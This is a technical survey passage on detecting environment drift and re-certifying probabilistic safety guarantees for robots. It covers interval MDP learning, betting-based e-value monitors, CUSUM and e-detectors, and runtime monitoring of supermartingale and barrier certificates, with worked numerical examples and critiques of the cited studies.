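Confidence intervals of this kind assume that p was constant while the robot collected its data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for environments where p may change. "Anytime" means one can stop learning at any point and compute a policy for the worst case within the current intervals.

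In their method, each end of an interval is a weighted average of the old end and the new data:

new end = (n × old end + openings) / (n + attempts).

The strength, n, is how many attempts the old endpoint counts for. The method keeps a low and a high strength for each interval. It uses the high one when the new data agree with the old interval and the low one when they conflict, so conflicting data have more influence.

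For example, suppose the old interval for p is 0.58 to 0.62, with strengths of 100 and 200. The hinge rusts, and only 30 of the next 100 attempts succeed. The observed rate of 0.3 is below the lower end, so the lower end conflicts with the data and is updated with the weaker strength, to (58 + 30)/200 = 0.44. The upper end doesn't conflict, so it is updated with the greater strength and moves more slowly, to (124 + 30)/300 = 0.51. The interval has widened from 0.04 to 0.07, which reflects the new uncertainty about p.

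The paper's printed rule is slightly different. If any outcome of an action is rarer than its interval allows, all the lower ends use the low strength, and if any outcome is more common than its interval allows, all the upper ends use it too. Here openings have become too rare and failed attempts too common, so both ends use the low strength and the new interval is 0.44 to 0.46. This interval has shifted and narrowed, so the widening the paper describes doesn't always happen.

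Under either rule, the new interval still excludes the true value of 0.3. If f is known to be 0.02, the worst-case satisfaction probability is 0.44/0.46 = 0.957, so the robot would keep using a door that no longer meets the requirement. Another 100 attempts with the same strengths would lower the interval's lower end to 0.37 and the worst case to 0.949, just below the required level.

Those strengths grow by one with each attempt unless they are capped. After 10,000 attempts on the old hinge, the lower end would need another 25,000 on the rusty one to drop below 0.38, and the robot would fall about 500 times during those attempts. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths when the environment may change. A lower cap makes the method react faster but leaves it with less data to average over.

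They tested this on a chain of 30 states. Initially, the best action moved the agent one state forward with probability 0.95 and sent it back to the start with probability 0.05. Another action had these probabilities reversed. After between 100 and 100,000 runs, they swapped the two actions, so the old best policy almost never reached the end. Of the three methods tested, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it did so faster with lower caps. They also tested a betting game in which the chance of winning a bet fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

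These tests measured the learned policy's performance, not whether the intervals supported a certificate. The agent also explored at random, and in some tests it took an action other than its preferred one 20% of the time. Without random exploration, an agent that has settled on one action may never discover that another has become better. A deployed robot can rarely experiment this way, and a certificate for its usual policy wouldn't cover the exploratory actions.

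A bigger problem for certification is that the intervals shrink too quickly. In most of the experiments, each interval started at almost 0 to 1, with strengths of 5 and 10. After one batch of 1,000 attempts at the door, the interval would be about 0.01 wide. But the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.015, so the interval would contain the true p only about a quarter of the time. Suilen and colleagues found that their worst-case predictions were usually lower than the policy's true performance. The method is therefore useful for choosing a policy, but it doesn't provide a stated level of confidence.

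The paper also tests intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, but leaves them out of the experiments with a changing environment because their guarantee no longer applies there. Even for a fixed environment, the paper describes the correction for covering all transitions at once incorrectly. It narrows the intervals by dividing each one's width by the number of transitions, when the guarantee requires wider intervals, obtained by dividing the permitted error rate by that number.

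### Changing the model, controller and proof together

When the environment changes, the model may need different equations as well as different numbers. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) deals with this for systems such as cars, whose motion follows differential equations. Its properties have the form "always safe" and hold for every behaviour the model allows, so they involve no probabilities.

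A verification-preserving model update takes a model of the environment, a controller and a computer-checked proof, and produces a new model and controller with a new proof. For example, one update makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. It adds the equations for this motion, changes the controller to stay clear of the whole circle, and adds the proof steps needed for circular motion. Other updates add noise to the motion or replace a symbol, such as the braking force, with a measured value. Most of this work happens before deployment because changing proofs takes a lot of computation.

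The result is a set of candidate models, each with its own proof. During operation, the system takes only actions that are safe in every remaining candidate and discards any candidate that conflicts with the motion it observes. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, but 12.5 metres if they slow it by only 4. While both candidates remain, the car must allow 12.5 metres. Once a brake test rules out the weaker value, 10 metres is enough.

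Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration. The method caused no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method from the same group. The factor changed only between episodes and the candidate models were built to include it, so the test gives little evidence of how the method handles changes that nobody modelled.

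The proof also assumes that the same candidate stays accurate throughout, so the guarantee can fail if the environment drifts. Suppose the car rules out the weaker brakes on a dry day, and rain then weakens its braking. If the car starts braking 10 metres before an obstacle, it now hits the obstacle at 4.5 metres per second. The observed braking also contradicts the only remaining candidate, so the car discards that one too. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe in all remaining candidates. With no candidates left, it allows every action, so an implementation needs a separate rule for that case, such as stopping the car.

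One variant of the algorithm restores all the candidates whenever the car starts a new subtask, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing after an intersection. This helps if the weather changes between subtasks, but not if it changes during one. A candidate that assumes only that the brakes can decelerate the car by at least 4 m/s² would hold on both dry and wet days, but the car would then always have to allow 12.5 metres for stopping.

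## How can deployment data show that the environment has changed?

Changes such as rust and floor wear happen without notice, so the evidence that a model no longer fits usually has to come from the robot's own record of states, actions and next states. As the record grows, a monitor compares it with the model and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

Repeating a test after every step makes a false alarm more likely. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, running it every day on that day's data gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks, even if nothing has changed. Betting monitors avoid this problem.

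### Betting against the model

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and thinks the model is wrong. Before each step, the gambler stakes everything and names a payoff for every possible next state. If the payoff for the state that occurs is 1.1, the gambler's wealth grows by 10%. A bet is fair if its expected payoff under the model is at most 1. For an interval model, this must be true for all transition probabilities inside the intervals. After t steps, the wealth is the product of the payoffs so far:

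W = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₜ.

As long as the environment matches the model, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1, whatever the strategy. By Markov's inequality, for each step, the probability that the wealth is at least 1/α is therefore at most α. Ville's inequality shows more strongly that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

To see why, consider a second gambler who copies the first but stops betting once their wealth reaches 1/α. This strategy is also fair, so the second gambler's expected wealth is at most 1. At step t, the second gambler has at least 1/α if and only if the first has reached 1/α by then. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most α for every t. A betting monitor computes such a wealth from the record and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. For a false-alarm level of 5%, the threshold is 20, and the level holds even if the monitor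 runs for years.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot on a row of cells. At each step the robot tries to move left or right, and if it fails, it slips one cell in the other direction. According to the model, a move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves left with probability 0.55.

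Suppose the robot always tries to move right, and the monitor's bet pays 1.1 if it succeeds and 0.4 if it slips. The expected payoff under the model is highest when the success probability is 0.85. It is then 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 = 0.045

per step. This is the bet's growth rate. The alarm needs ln 20 = 3.0, so it comes after about 3.0/0.045 = 67 steps. In general, the expected delay is about ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove for likelihood-ratio tests, an important class of bets, that the error in this estimate grows only as the square root of ln(1/α).

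The growth rate uses logarithms because payoffs multiply. Kurečka and colleagues also consider a bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip. Its expected payoff in the wind is 1.12, higher than the first bet's 1.065, but a single slip reduces the wealth to zero for good. With this bet, the monitor raises an alarm only if the first 19 outcomes are all successes, which happens 38% of the time.

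### How long an alarm takes

When the wind is known, the best fair bet pays each outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the closest distribution the model allows. For moves to the right, that distribution has a success probability of 0.85, so the bet pays 0.95/0.85 = 1.118 for a success and 0.05/0.15 = 0.333 for a failure. This bet reduces the delay from 67 steps to 59.

Lowering the false-alarm level α adds relatively little delay because the delay depends on the logarithm of α. With the original bet, going from α = 0.05 to 0.001 increases the delay from 67 steps to 154. Smaller changes in the environment take far longer to detect. If moves to the right succeeded with probability 0.87, only 0.02 outside the interval, even the best bet would need about 1,840 steps.

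Changes in the rate of rare events are the hardest to detect. Suppose floor wear doubles the 100-step robot's risk per step from 0.0005 to 0.001. The best bet then takes about 15,500 steps, or 155 runs, to raise an alarm, and the robot will have become unsafe about 15 times by then. Monitoring a more frequent event that also depends on the floor, such as wheel slip, is much better, provided that the model predicts it. If the model assigns a transition zero probability, observing it once is enough for an alarm.

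The intervals also make alarms more informative. A model with exact probabilities learned from data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so, as Kurečka and colleagues point out, users would learn nothing new from an alarm. With intervals, the monitor can ignore errors that the certificate already allows for. An alarm is then evidence that a probability has left its interval and that the certificate is therefore no longer justified.

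### Transitions, scores and features

In practice nobody knows the wind in advance, so the monitor has to learn which bets work. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for any monitor with false-alarm level α on an interval model, some betting monitor with the same level raises its alarm no later on any record that the model allows. How soon a betting monitor raises its alarm depends on which information its bets use and how quickly it learns to use that information.

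A monitor can estimate every transition probability separately and bet on the estimates. With enough data, it can detect any mismatch in the states that the robot keeps visiting. But it has to estimate the wind's effect separately in every cell, even though the wind is the same everywhere.

Another approach combines all steps into a single score for how well the model predicts. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses scores such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened (1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. If the model predicts a success with probability 0.75, the score is 0.125 after a success and 1.125 after a slip.

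The basic monitor reports an interval for the average expected score so far, rather than raising an alarm. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the intervals it ever reports are correct. For a model that correctly predicts 0.75, the formula gives an interval of about ±0.08 after 1,000 steps and ±0.02 after 10,000. A weighted version can give more weight to certain transitions, such as those out of a set of safe states that the robot should never be able to leave.

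Pooling all the steps makes learning fast but can hide a mismatch. If the model's predicted success probability of 0.75 were right, the average score would be 0.375. In the wind, it is 0.175 for moves to the right, where the robot succeeds more often than predicted, and 0.575 for moves to the left. A robot that moves in both directions equally often averages 0.375, the same as if the model were right. Kurečka and colleagues show that no bet based only on the predicted probabilities can detect the wind for such a robot.

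Comparing two models on the same record can help. Henzinger and colleagues' differential monitor estimates the difference between their average scores, and in their tests a few hundred observations were often enough to show which model was better. In the example, a model that includes the wind would score 0.295, clearly better than the wrong model's 0.375. But this comparison is only possible if someone has thought to include the wind. The wrong model looks good when compared with a reference model that gives both neighbours equal probability, which scores 0.5.

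Kurečka and colleagues propose a compromise in which the user chooses which facts about each possible next state, called features, the bets may use. For the row of cells, the next cell's position is a good feature because it lets the monitor learn to bet on "further right" in every cell at once.

The monitor learns by dividing its starting wealth equally among 300 betting rules with randomly chosen settings. The combined strategy is still fair. Even if only one rule does well, the alarm comes at the latest when that rule has multiplied its share by 6,000, instead of the 20 needed if it had started with all the wealth. At a steady growth rate, this takes 2.9 times as long.

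They compared the approaches on a row of 13 cells, with α = 0.05 and a robot that tried to move left 90% of the time. These are the average numbers of steps until the alarm:

| What the bets use | Best setting known in advance | Setting learned from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Each transition separately | – | 2,100 |
| Prediction scores | 650 | 1,200 |
| Position of the next cell | 175 | 350 |
| True dynamics | 130 | – |

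The monitor that uses prediction scores is slowed more by missing information than by having to learn, since even its best setting takes five times as long to detect a change as a monitor that knows the true dynamics. The position-based monitor has nearly all the information it needs and is slowed mainly by having to learn.

The main experiments covered 925 cases in 23 environments, with 300 simulated runs of 10,000 steps per case. Eighteen of the environments were standard test models, such as communication protocols, and Kurečka and colleagues altered the model's probabilities in nine ways. The other five were grids with a wind that the model left out. In the 148 cases where the environment matched the model, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5%.

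The study measured missed mismatches on the 210,221 runs in which a monitor that knew the true dynamics raised an alarm. Its general-purpose monitor, which used features based on the predicted probabilities, missed 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the transition-based one. On the grids, however, the score-based monitor missed 66%. A version of the study's monitor that used positions detected mismatches in nearly twice as many grid runs as the general-purpose version and 5.6 times as many as the transition-based monitor.

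These results probably overstate how well the monitors would work in deployment. Many of the altered models were badly wrong. In some, for instance, the largest and smallest probabilities in each state were swapped, whereas floor wear is more likely to cause small changes. Position is also an ideal feature for detecting a wind, and an engineer who doesn't know what might change can't choose features so well.

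### Changes that come later

In all these experiments, the mismatch was present from the first step. That is the right test for detecting a model that was wrong from the start, but drift begins at an unknown time, possibly after years of normal operation. A monitor designed to detect an initial mismatch can be very slow to detect drift.

With the bet that pays 1.1 and 0.4, the monitor loses wealth while there is no wind. Moves to the right then succeed with probability 0.75, as the model allows, and the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.158 per step on average. If the wind starts after 1,000 steps, the logarithm must first recover from a loss of about 158, so the alarm comes about 3,590 steps after the change instead of 67.

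A monitor that learns the success probability from the record can still be slow to detect a change. It can avoid losses in calm weather by not betting while its estimate lies inside the interval. But if the estimate is 0.75 after 1,000 calm moves, the monitor won't start betting until another 1,000 moves, all windy, have raised the estimate above 0.85.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from the 1950s that solves the problem by forgetting losses. It tracks

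S = max(0, previous S + ln e),

where e is the latest payoff, and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold ln b. This is like topping the gambler's wealth back up to 1 whenever it falls below. At worst, the wealth is 1 when the change comes, so the expected delay is about ln b divided by the growth rate, whether the change comes after a minute or after ten years.

The top-ups add money that wasn't won by betting, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. A CUSUM monitor that runs long enough will usually give a false alarm. The usual measure is therefore the average run length, which is the expected number of steps until the first false alarm if nothing changes.

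*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a lower bound on the average run length, the expected number of steps before a false alarm, without assuming a particular family of distributions. A simple e-detector adds a new gambler with 1 unit at every step, lets all the gamblers keep betting, and raises an alarm when their total wealth reaches b. As long as the environment matches the model, their expected total wealth is at most what they started with, one unit per step. The total is at least b at the alarm, so the expected number of steps until then is also at least b. CUSUM uses only the richest gambler's wealth, which never exceeds the total, so the same bound applies.

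Setting b to 10,000 ensures an average run length of at least 10,000 steps, and the delay with the original bet is then about 206 steps. At ten steps per second, 10,000 steps last only 17 minutes, so an operator would want far fewer false alarms. One false alarm per year of continuous running requires b to be about 315 million, which increases the delay only to about 440 steps, or 44 seconds.

Lorden proved in 1971 that, when the average run length is long, no method can have a worst-case expected delay much shorter than the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the best possible growth rate. For an average run length of 10,000 steps and the wind in the example, this limit is about 180 steps, compared with 206 for the original bet.

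An operator who wants to limit the probability of ever having a false alarm can still use restarts, but must give later gamblers less money. For example, the gambler who starts at step k could get 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the starting amounts add up to 1. Ville's inequality then applies again, and raising the alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches 20 keeps α at 0.05. However, the delay grows slowly with the age of the system, and is about 685 steps for a change after a million steps.

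### Changes nobody has described

The simplest way to prepare for several possible changes is to run several detectors and average their wealth. For instance, one could bet on moves to the right and another on moves to the left. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that this mixture is itself an e-detector with the same bound on the average run length. The number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on how much the new distributions differ from the old ones.

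Other methods compare new data with old and don't need a model. Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, keep a reference record from before the change and a window of recent steps. They measure the average similarity between transitions within the window, within the reference record, and across the two. If both groups come from the same distribution, these averages nearly agree. The method subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the discrepancy and adds up the results, as in CUSUM.

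Comparing pairs of consecutive states can reveal a change in the dynamics even when the frequencies of single states stay the same. For example, a robot that switches between two rooms with probability 0.1 per step spends half its time in each. If the probability rises to 0.5, the robot switches five times as often but still spends half its time in each room.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average run length grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows at most about linearly. The delay therefore grows at most about logarithmically with the average run length, as before. However, they assume that the system forgets its starting state at a guaranteed rate, both before and after the change. A robot that can get stuck forever in either of two places doesn't satisfy this assumption. Their bounds also contain constants that depend on the unknown dynamics, so they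 set the allowance by hand before each experiment. In two small simulations, the total began to rise soon after the noise's variance doubled or its mean shifted, but these simulations provide little evidence about how often the method would give false alarms in practice.

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats each run as a string of states and counts the edits needed to turn one run into another. For example, one insertion turns "hall, office, dock" into "hall, hall, office, dock". If recent runs differ from old ones more than the old ones differ from each other, the environment may have changed. The method needs neither a model nor a reward signal. But the edit count alone doesn't set a false-alarm rate, so a statistical test is also needed to decide how large a difference justifies an alarm.

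All comparisons with old data are limited for re-certification because they test whether the environment has changed, while the certificate depends on whether the environment fits the model. If the model was wrong from the start and the environment hasn't changed since, these comparisons should raise no alarm. A monitor that tests the model can detect both an initial error in the model and a later change in the environment.

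### Choosing a threshold and responding to an alarm

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli, 2022) studies a system with one controller for the old environment and another for the new one. If the system switches too early, it uses the new controller in the old environment, and if it switches too late, it uses the old controller in the new environment. Both mistakes incur a penalty at each step, and the aim is to minimise the total.

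They prove that, under some approximations, the best rule is to switch when the evidence passes a threshold that depends on the current state. This makes sense because the next few steps can be much more informative in some states than in others. The method requires knowing both environments and how likely a change is at each step, so it might work for a floor that is either dry or wet, but not for an unforeseen hazard.

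If the new environment is unknown, the system can fall back on learning. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) describes a policy that works in stages. It starts each stage with the best actions for a worst-case model and tests whether the data fit that model. If they don't, it uses a standard learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. The stages get longer and false alarms rarer, and the expected delay is logarithmic. However, Wang and Si assume that the environment stays the same, so their test is designed to detect a wrong model rather than drift. Their results also concern average reward, so a certificate for the original policy wouldn't cover the learning phase. A safety-critical robot might do better to stop or switch to a slower policy that is already certified.

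### What monitors miss

Monitoring provides no data about states that the robot doesn't visit. In the earlier example, the robot crosses the ramp in 1% of its runs, and wear raises the risk there from 0.0005 to 0.1005. The best bet needs about seven crossings to detect this change, or about 700 runs. This delay does little harm under the old policy, which rarely uses the ramp. But if a retrained policy uses the ramp in every run, its risk rises by up to 0.1, and the old policy's record, which contains no alarms, gives almost no warning of this. Whoever certifies the new policy should therefore check how much data there is for the states that it will visit most.

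Policy updates can also look like drift. If a new policy takes a different route, a monitor that compares old and new runs may raise an alarm even though the environment hasn't changed. Lee and Shim avoid this by keeping the policy fixed. After an update, the operator of such a monitor needs a new reference record. Monitors that test the model's prediction for the action actually taken don't have this problem, because their bets remain fair under any policy, even one that is still learning.

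An update can still affect how well these monitors work. In the 13-cell example, the score-based monitor detects the wind because the robot mostly moves left. If an update made the robot move in both directions equally often, the monitor would never gather evidence of the wind, and its output would not reveal the difference.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is right. A monitor whose every bet returns 1 never raises a false alarm, but only because it never raises any alarm. For a more realistic case, suppose the 100-step robot's risk has doubled to 0.001 and the monitor has raised no alarm in 5,000 steps. Even the best possible bet would need three times as many steps on average, so the lack of an alarm is very weak evidence that the risk is unchanged.

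An operator who wants positive evidence needs an estimate with an error bound. For example, if the 100-step robot becomes unsafe twice in 10,000 steps and the risk per step is constant, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound puts that risk below 0.00063 at 95% confidence. This supports a satisfaction probability of at least 0.939, which meets a requirement of 0.90 but not 0.95. The intervals of Henzinger and colleagues are similar but don't assume a constant environment, so they describe only the model's record so far, and the environment may change at the next step.

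## Can the certificate be tested directly instead of the model?

A model can become wrong in ways that don't matter to the certified property. The robot from the first section moves 0.01 towards its target at each step, or slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. If new tyres reduce the slip probability to 0.15, it arrives sooner, but the best bet against the old model raises an alarm after about 100 steps. An interval model can prevent such alarms only if someone has chosen a suitable interval for every transition.

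The key condition in a supermartingale certificate is a limit on the expected change of a function at each step. A monitor can test this condition using one number per step, the change in the function's value. It doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities, so it also works for robots with continuous positions and speeds, which rarely visit exactly the same state twice.

### Turning a certificate into a bet

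Giacobbe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of condition. One kind limits the function's value in some region, for example "at least 1 in every unsafe state", and the monitor can check it by evaluating the function. The other requires the function to decrease in expectation, which is harder to check because a single rise does not prove that the condition is violated. The robot's distance to its target rises on a quarter of all steps even on a level floor.

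Their monitor turns each step into a score:

score = (change in value + required decrease) / B.

The score is positive when the function has fallen by less than required. If the condition holds, the score's expected value is at most 0. Before the step, the monitor fixes B at a value large enough to keep the score from falling below −1. It then bets a fraction λ of its wealth, and the step multiplies its total wealth by 1 + λ × score. As long as the condition holds, these bets don't increase its wealth on average, so an alarm at wealth 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α, as in the previous section.

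For the robot, the function is the distance to the target, the required decrease is 0.005 and B is 0.02. A slip then scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25, and the average score on a level floor is 0.

Choosing B well takes some knowledge of the system. A cruder but still valid choice leaves out the required decrease and divides by the current distance. At distance 5, a slip then scores 0.002 and a forward step −0.002, so the average stays negative as long as the robot makes any progress. A monitor using these scores can't detect when progress drops below 0.005 per step.

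The monitor sets each stake by predicting the next score from past ones. It can weight all past scores equally, or favour recent ones or those from nearby states. To catch late changes, it also opens new accounts at regular intervals, like the later gamblers in the previous section. In the tests on control systems, it opened one every 256 steps, with the same shares of 1/(k(k + 1)). After 10,000 steps, the newest account starts with 1/1,640 of the money, and that share has to grow about 33,000-fold instead of 20-fold. This requires 3.5 times as much evidence on the logarithmic scale.

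The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the monitor never raises an alarm while the condition has held at every step so far. This guarantee concerns only the states the robot visits. Once the condition has failed at a single step, the theorem no longer limits later alarms, even if the failure ended long ago.

### The hill robot

Suppose the robot now meets the hill between distances 7 and 3, with slope parameter a = 0.1, so the slip probability rises from 0.25 at the foot to 0.35 at the steepest point. The mean decrease in distance there is 0.65 × 0.01 − 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.003, less than the required 0.005. The condition fails everywhere on the hill.

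At the steepest point, the average score is 0.1 and the best stake is 0.53, which makes the logarithm of the wealth grow by 0.025 per step. A monitor that started at the foot of the hill and was given the hill's shape in advance would typically raise an alarm after about 430 steps, shortly before the steepest point. A monitor that has to learn its stakes takes longer. Even after learning the average score at the steepest point, the simpler of the two rules that Giacobbe and colleagues propose would stake only about 0.21 there and collect evidence about two-thirds as fast as the best stake.

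The alarm is correct about the original certificate, but the robot still reaches its target with probability 1. Its mean progress is at least 0.003 per step everywhere, so the same distance function with a required decrease of 0.003 is a valid certificate of arrival.

Whether the hill is harmless depends on the property, though. The original certificate also bounds the robot's average arrival time at about 1,800 steps, because the robot must cover a distance of 9 at 0.005 per step. With the hill, the average is about 2,020. If the robot must arrive within 2,000 steps, the hill lowers its probability of doing so from over 99% to roughly 40%. An operator with this deadline should react to the alarm, while one who needs only eventual arrival can ignore it.

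The second operator could have avoided the alarm by choosing a smaller required decrease. Any positive value is enough to prove eventual arrival. With 0.0001, the condition holds as long as the slip probability is at most 0.495, so nothing on this hill would justify an alarm. But the monitor would also give no warning until the robot had almost stopped making progress.

### How well the monitor detects violations

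Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated controllers for a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a moving mass. In these systems they could compute exactly where the condition fails. Each row covers 50 runs of up to 32,768 steps with α = 0.05, and the numbers in brackets are median delays in steps, given where at least half the runs raised an alarm:

| Disturbance | Steps that break the condition | Average score on those steps | Alarms, all scores weighted equally | Alarms, nearby scores favoured |
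|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 24.9% | 0.015 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 37.6% | 0.031 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, rarer bursts of inflow | 5.5% | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, more frequent bursts | 11.0% | 0.006 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Mass, control 5% weaker | 100% | 0.010 | 19 | 16 |
| Mass, control 20% weaker | 100% | 0.038 | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the condition fails in some regions but holds on average over the run, so a monitor that weights all scores equally does not bet. Giving more weight to scores from nearby states solves this for the building, because the monitor can then limit its bets to the regions where the condition fails.

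The mass with 5% weaker control breaks the condition at every step, but most runs end without an alarm because the violation is too small compared with the noise. The paper proves an upper bound on the detection time for a persistent violation that grows with the inverse square of the average score. The bound is about 4,800 steps for an average score of 0.1, a 95% chance of detection and a suitable constant stake backed by all the money. The hill robot spends only about 1,000 steps on the slope, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an alarm there, although one is likely with good stakes.

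No single weighting was best in every test. Favouring recent scores reduced the median delay from 3,204 steps to 668 for violations that began only after thousands of steps. Neither weighting helped in a simple test process that broke the condition from the start, but favouring recent scores reduced the median delay from 2,241 steps to 1,349 for the mass with 20% weaker control.

The remaining tests used 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates under disturbed dynamics. When the monitor tested only whether the function's expected value rises, it raised an alarm in 43% of runs if it gave nearby scores more weight and in 11% if it weighted all scores equally. Requiring a decrease of 0.0005 on the same runs raised these figures to 78% and 72%. A run without an alarm may contain a missed violation or no violation, so these figures are not detection rates.

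### Barriers that nobody has proved

A certificate can also be invalid from the start, especially if a neural network learned it from samples. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor barrier functions, which must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must have an expected value that doesn't rise while the system is safe. If a function B meets all three conditions, a system that starts in state x stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x). Their null hypothesis is that the third condition holds at every step of the run. An alarm may therefore mean that the environment has changed or that the barrier was never valid.

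The simplest strategy is to bet as much as possible at every step. The wealth then equals the current value of B divided by its starting value, so for α = 0.05 the alarm comes when B reaches 20 times its starting value. If B starts above 0.05, it must exceed 1 to trigger the alarm, which may happen only after the system has become unsafe.

The hand-built certificate for the 100-step robot starts at 0.05, falls slowly while the robot is safe, and jumps to at least 1 when the robot becomes unsafe, so the alarm comes at the moment of the accident. No betting rule can raise the alarm earlier, because a certificate gives early warning only if its value tends to rise before a failure, and this one falls until the accident.

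Cao and colleagues' adaptive rule bases the stake on recent changes in B and bets nothing while B has been falling. They also let the alarm threshold vary over a run of known length. In runs of 400 steps with α = 0.05, they compare three settings:

- The constant threshold is 20, which limits the probability of a false alarm in a run to 5%.
- The patient threshold starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20 by the end. The total limit is still 5%, but only 0.7% of it can fall in the first half of the run.
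- The impatient threshold starts at 7.4 and rises to 20, which increases the limit to 13.6%.

The patient threshold can only delay or prevent alarms, so it makes sense when early false alarms are especially harmful. The impatient threshold is harder to justify from the bounds alone, because a constant threshold of 7.4 has the same 13.6% limit and raises the alarm at least as early in every run. The constant threshold may give more false alarms in practice, though.

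Cao and colleagues ran each test system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. For two systems with valid barriers, the adaptive rule with the constant threshold had an alarm rate of at most 0.9% from every starting state, compared with at most 4.8% for the simplest bet. For two systems with invalid barriers, the adaptive rule's alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states, while the simplest bet's did so from only 18% and 24%.

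For the two invalid barriers, the alarm rate alone didn't show how likely the system was to become unsafe. One barrier belonged to an oscillator disturbed by a random push from step 100 onwards. With the patient threshold, 47% of its runs raised an alarm, but none of the million runs became unsafe. The other belonged to a system with a learned controller and had been invalid from the start. Again 47% of runs raised an alarm, but 43% became unsafe if nobody intervened.

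This monitor also restarts with each run. Its false-alarm limit therefore applies to each run separately, and a violation too weak to show up within one run may never cause an alarm, however many runs the robot completes. An operator who wants one limit over all runs can divide α among them, but this raises the threshold and makes weak violations even harder to detect.

### Stopping a robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tested what happens when an alarm stops the system. They used a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It controlled a simulated arm in three household tasks, such as opening a drawer, and the arm counted as unsafe if it moved outside a box-shaped region around its workspace. Each of six faults either rotated the movement commands by 90 to 180 degrees or pushed the hand with a constant force.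 One of the rotation faults also suppressed the smallest movements. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

| 180 runs with faults | No stop | Stop at alarm | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | 137 | 137 | 33 |
| Runs that left the box | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Tasks completed | 12 | 10 | 101 |

Evaluating the barrier and updating the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average. At least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the box. Stopping those runs did little harm here, because the faulty arm rarely completed a task. With a mild fault that still allowed the arm to work, the same number of unnecessary stops would prevent many more tasks from being completed.

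Most of the remaining exits happened too fast for the monitor. In some runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The number of exits also depended heavily on the threshold, with 40 runs leaving the box under the constant threshold and 65 under the patient one. The test used the impatient threshold with α = 0.1, which guarantees only that at most 27% of runs raise a false alarm, although no run without a fault raised one. The faults were also severe, and reversing a robot's commands is much easier to detect than gradual wear.

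### Testing whether a safety margin is large enough

Both monitors assume that the certificate is valid until the data show otherwise. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, start from the opposite assumption. (An e-value is the wealth from a fair bet.)

They consider a safety filter that uses a model to predict the next value of a barrier function, where higher means safer. The filter adjusts the robot's action so that the predicted value exceeds a required minimum by a margin c. If the true value is at most c below the prediction, the robot still meets the minimum. A large margin protects against a bad model but makes the robot slow and cautious. The robot therefore starts with a fallback margin that engineers know is sufficient and tests whether smaller ones are also enough.

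For each smaller margin, the null hypothesis is that the margin is insufficient, meaning that at every step the shortfall exceeds it with at least a stated probability, such as 0.1. One version of the test multiplies the wealth by 1.05 after each step where the shortfall stays within the margin and by 0.55 after each step where it doesn't. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, the wealth passes 20 and the test certifies the margin. Each step outside the margin delays certification by about 13 steps.

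A lack of evidence is safe here because the robot keeps its fallback margin, whereas with the other two monitors the robot continues to rely on a certificate that may be wrong. The test also covers many candidate margins without dividing the error probability among them, because a larger margin always accumulates at least as much evidence as a smaller one.

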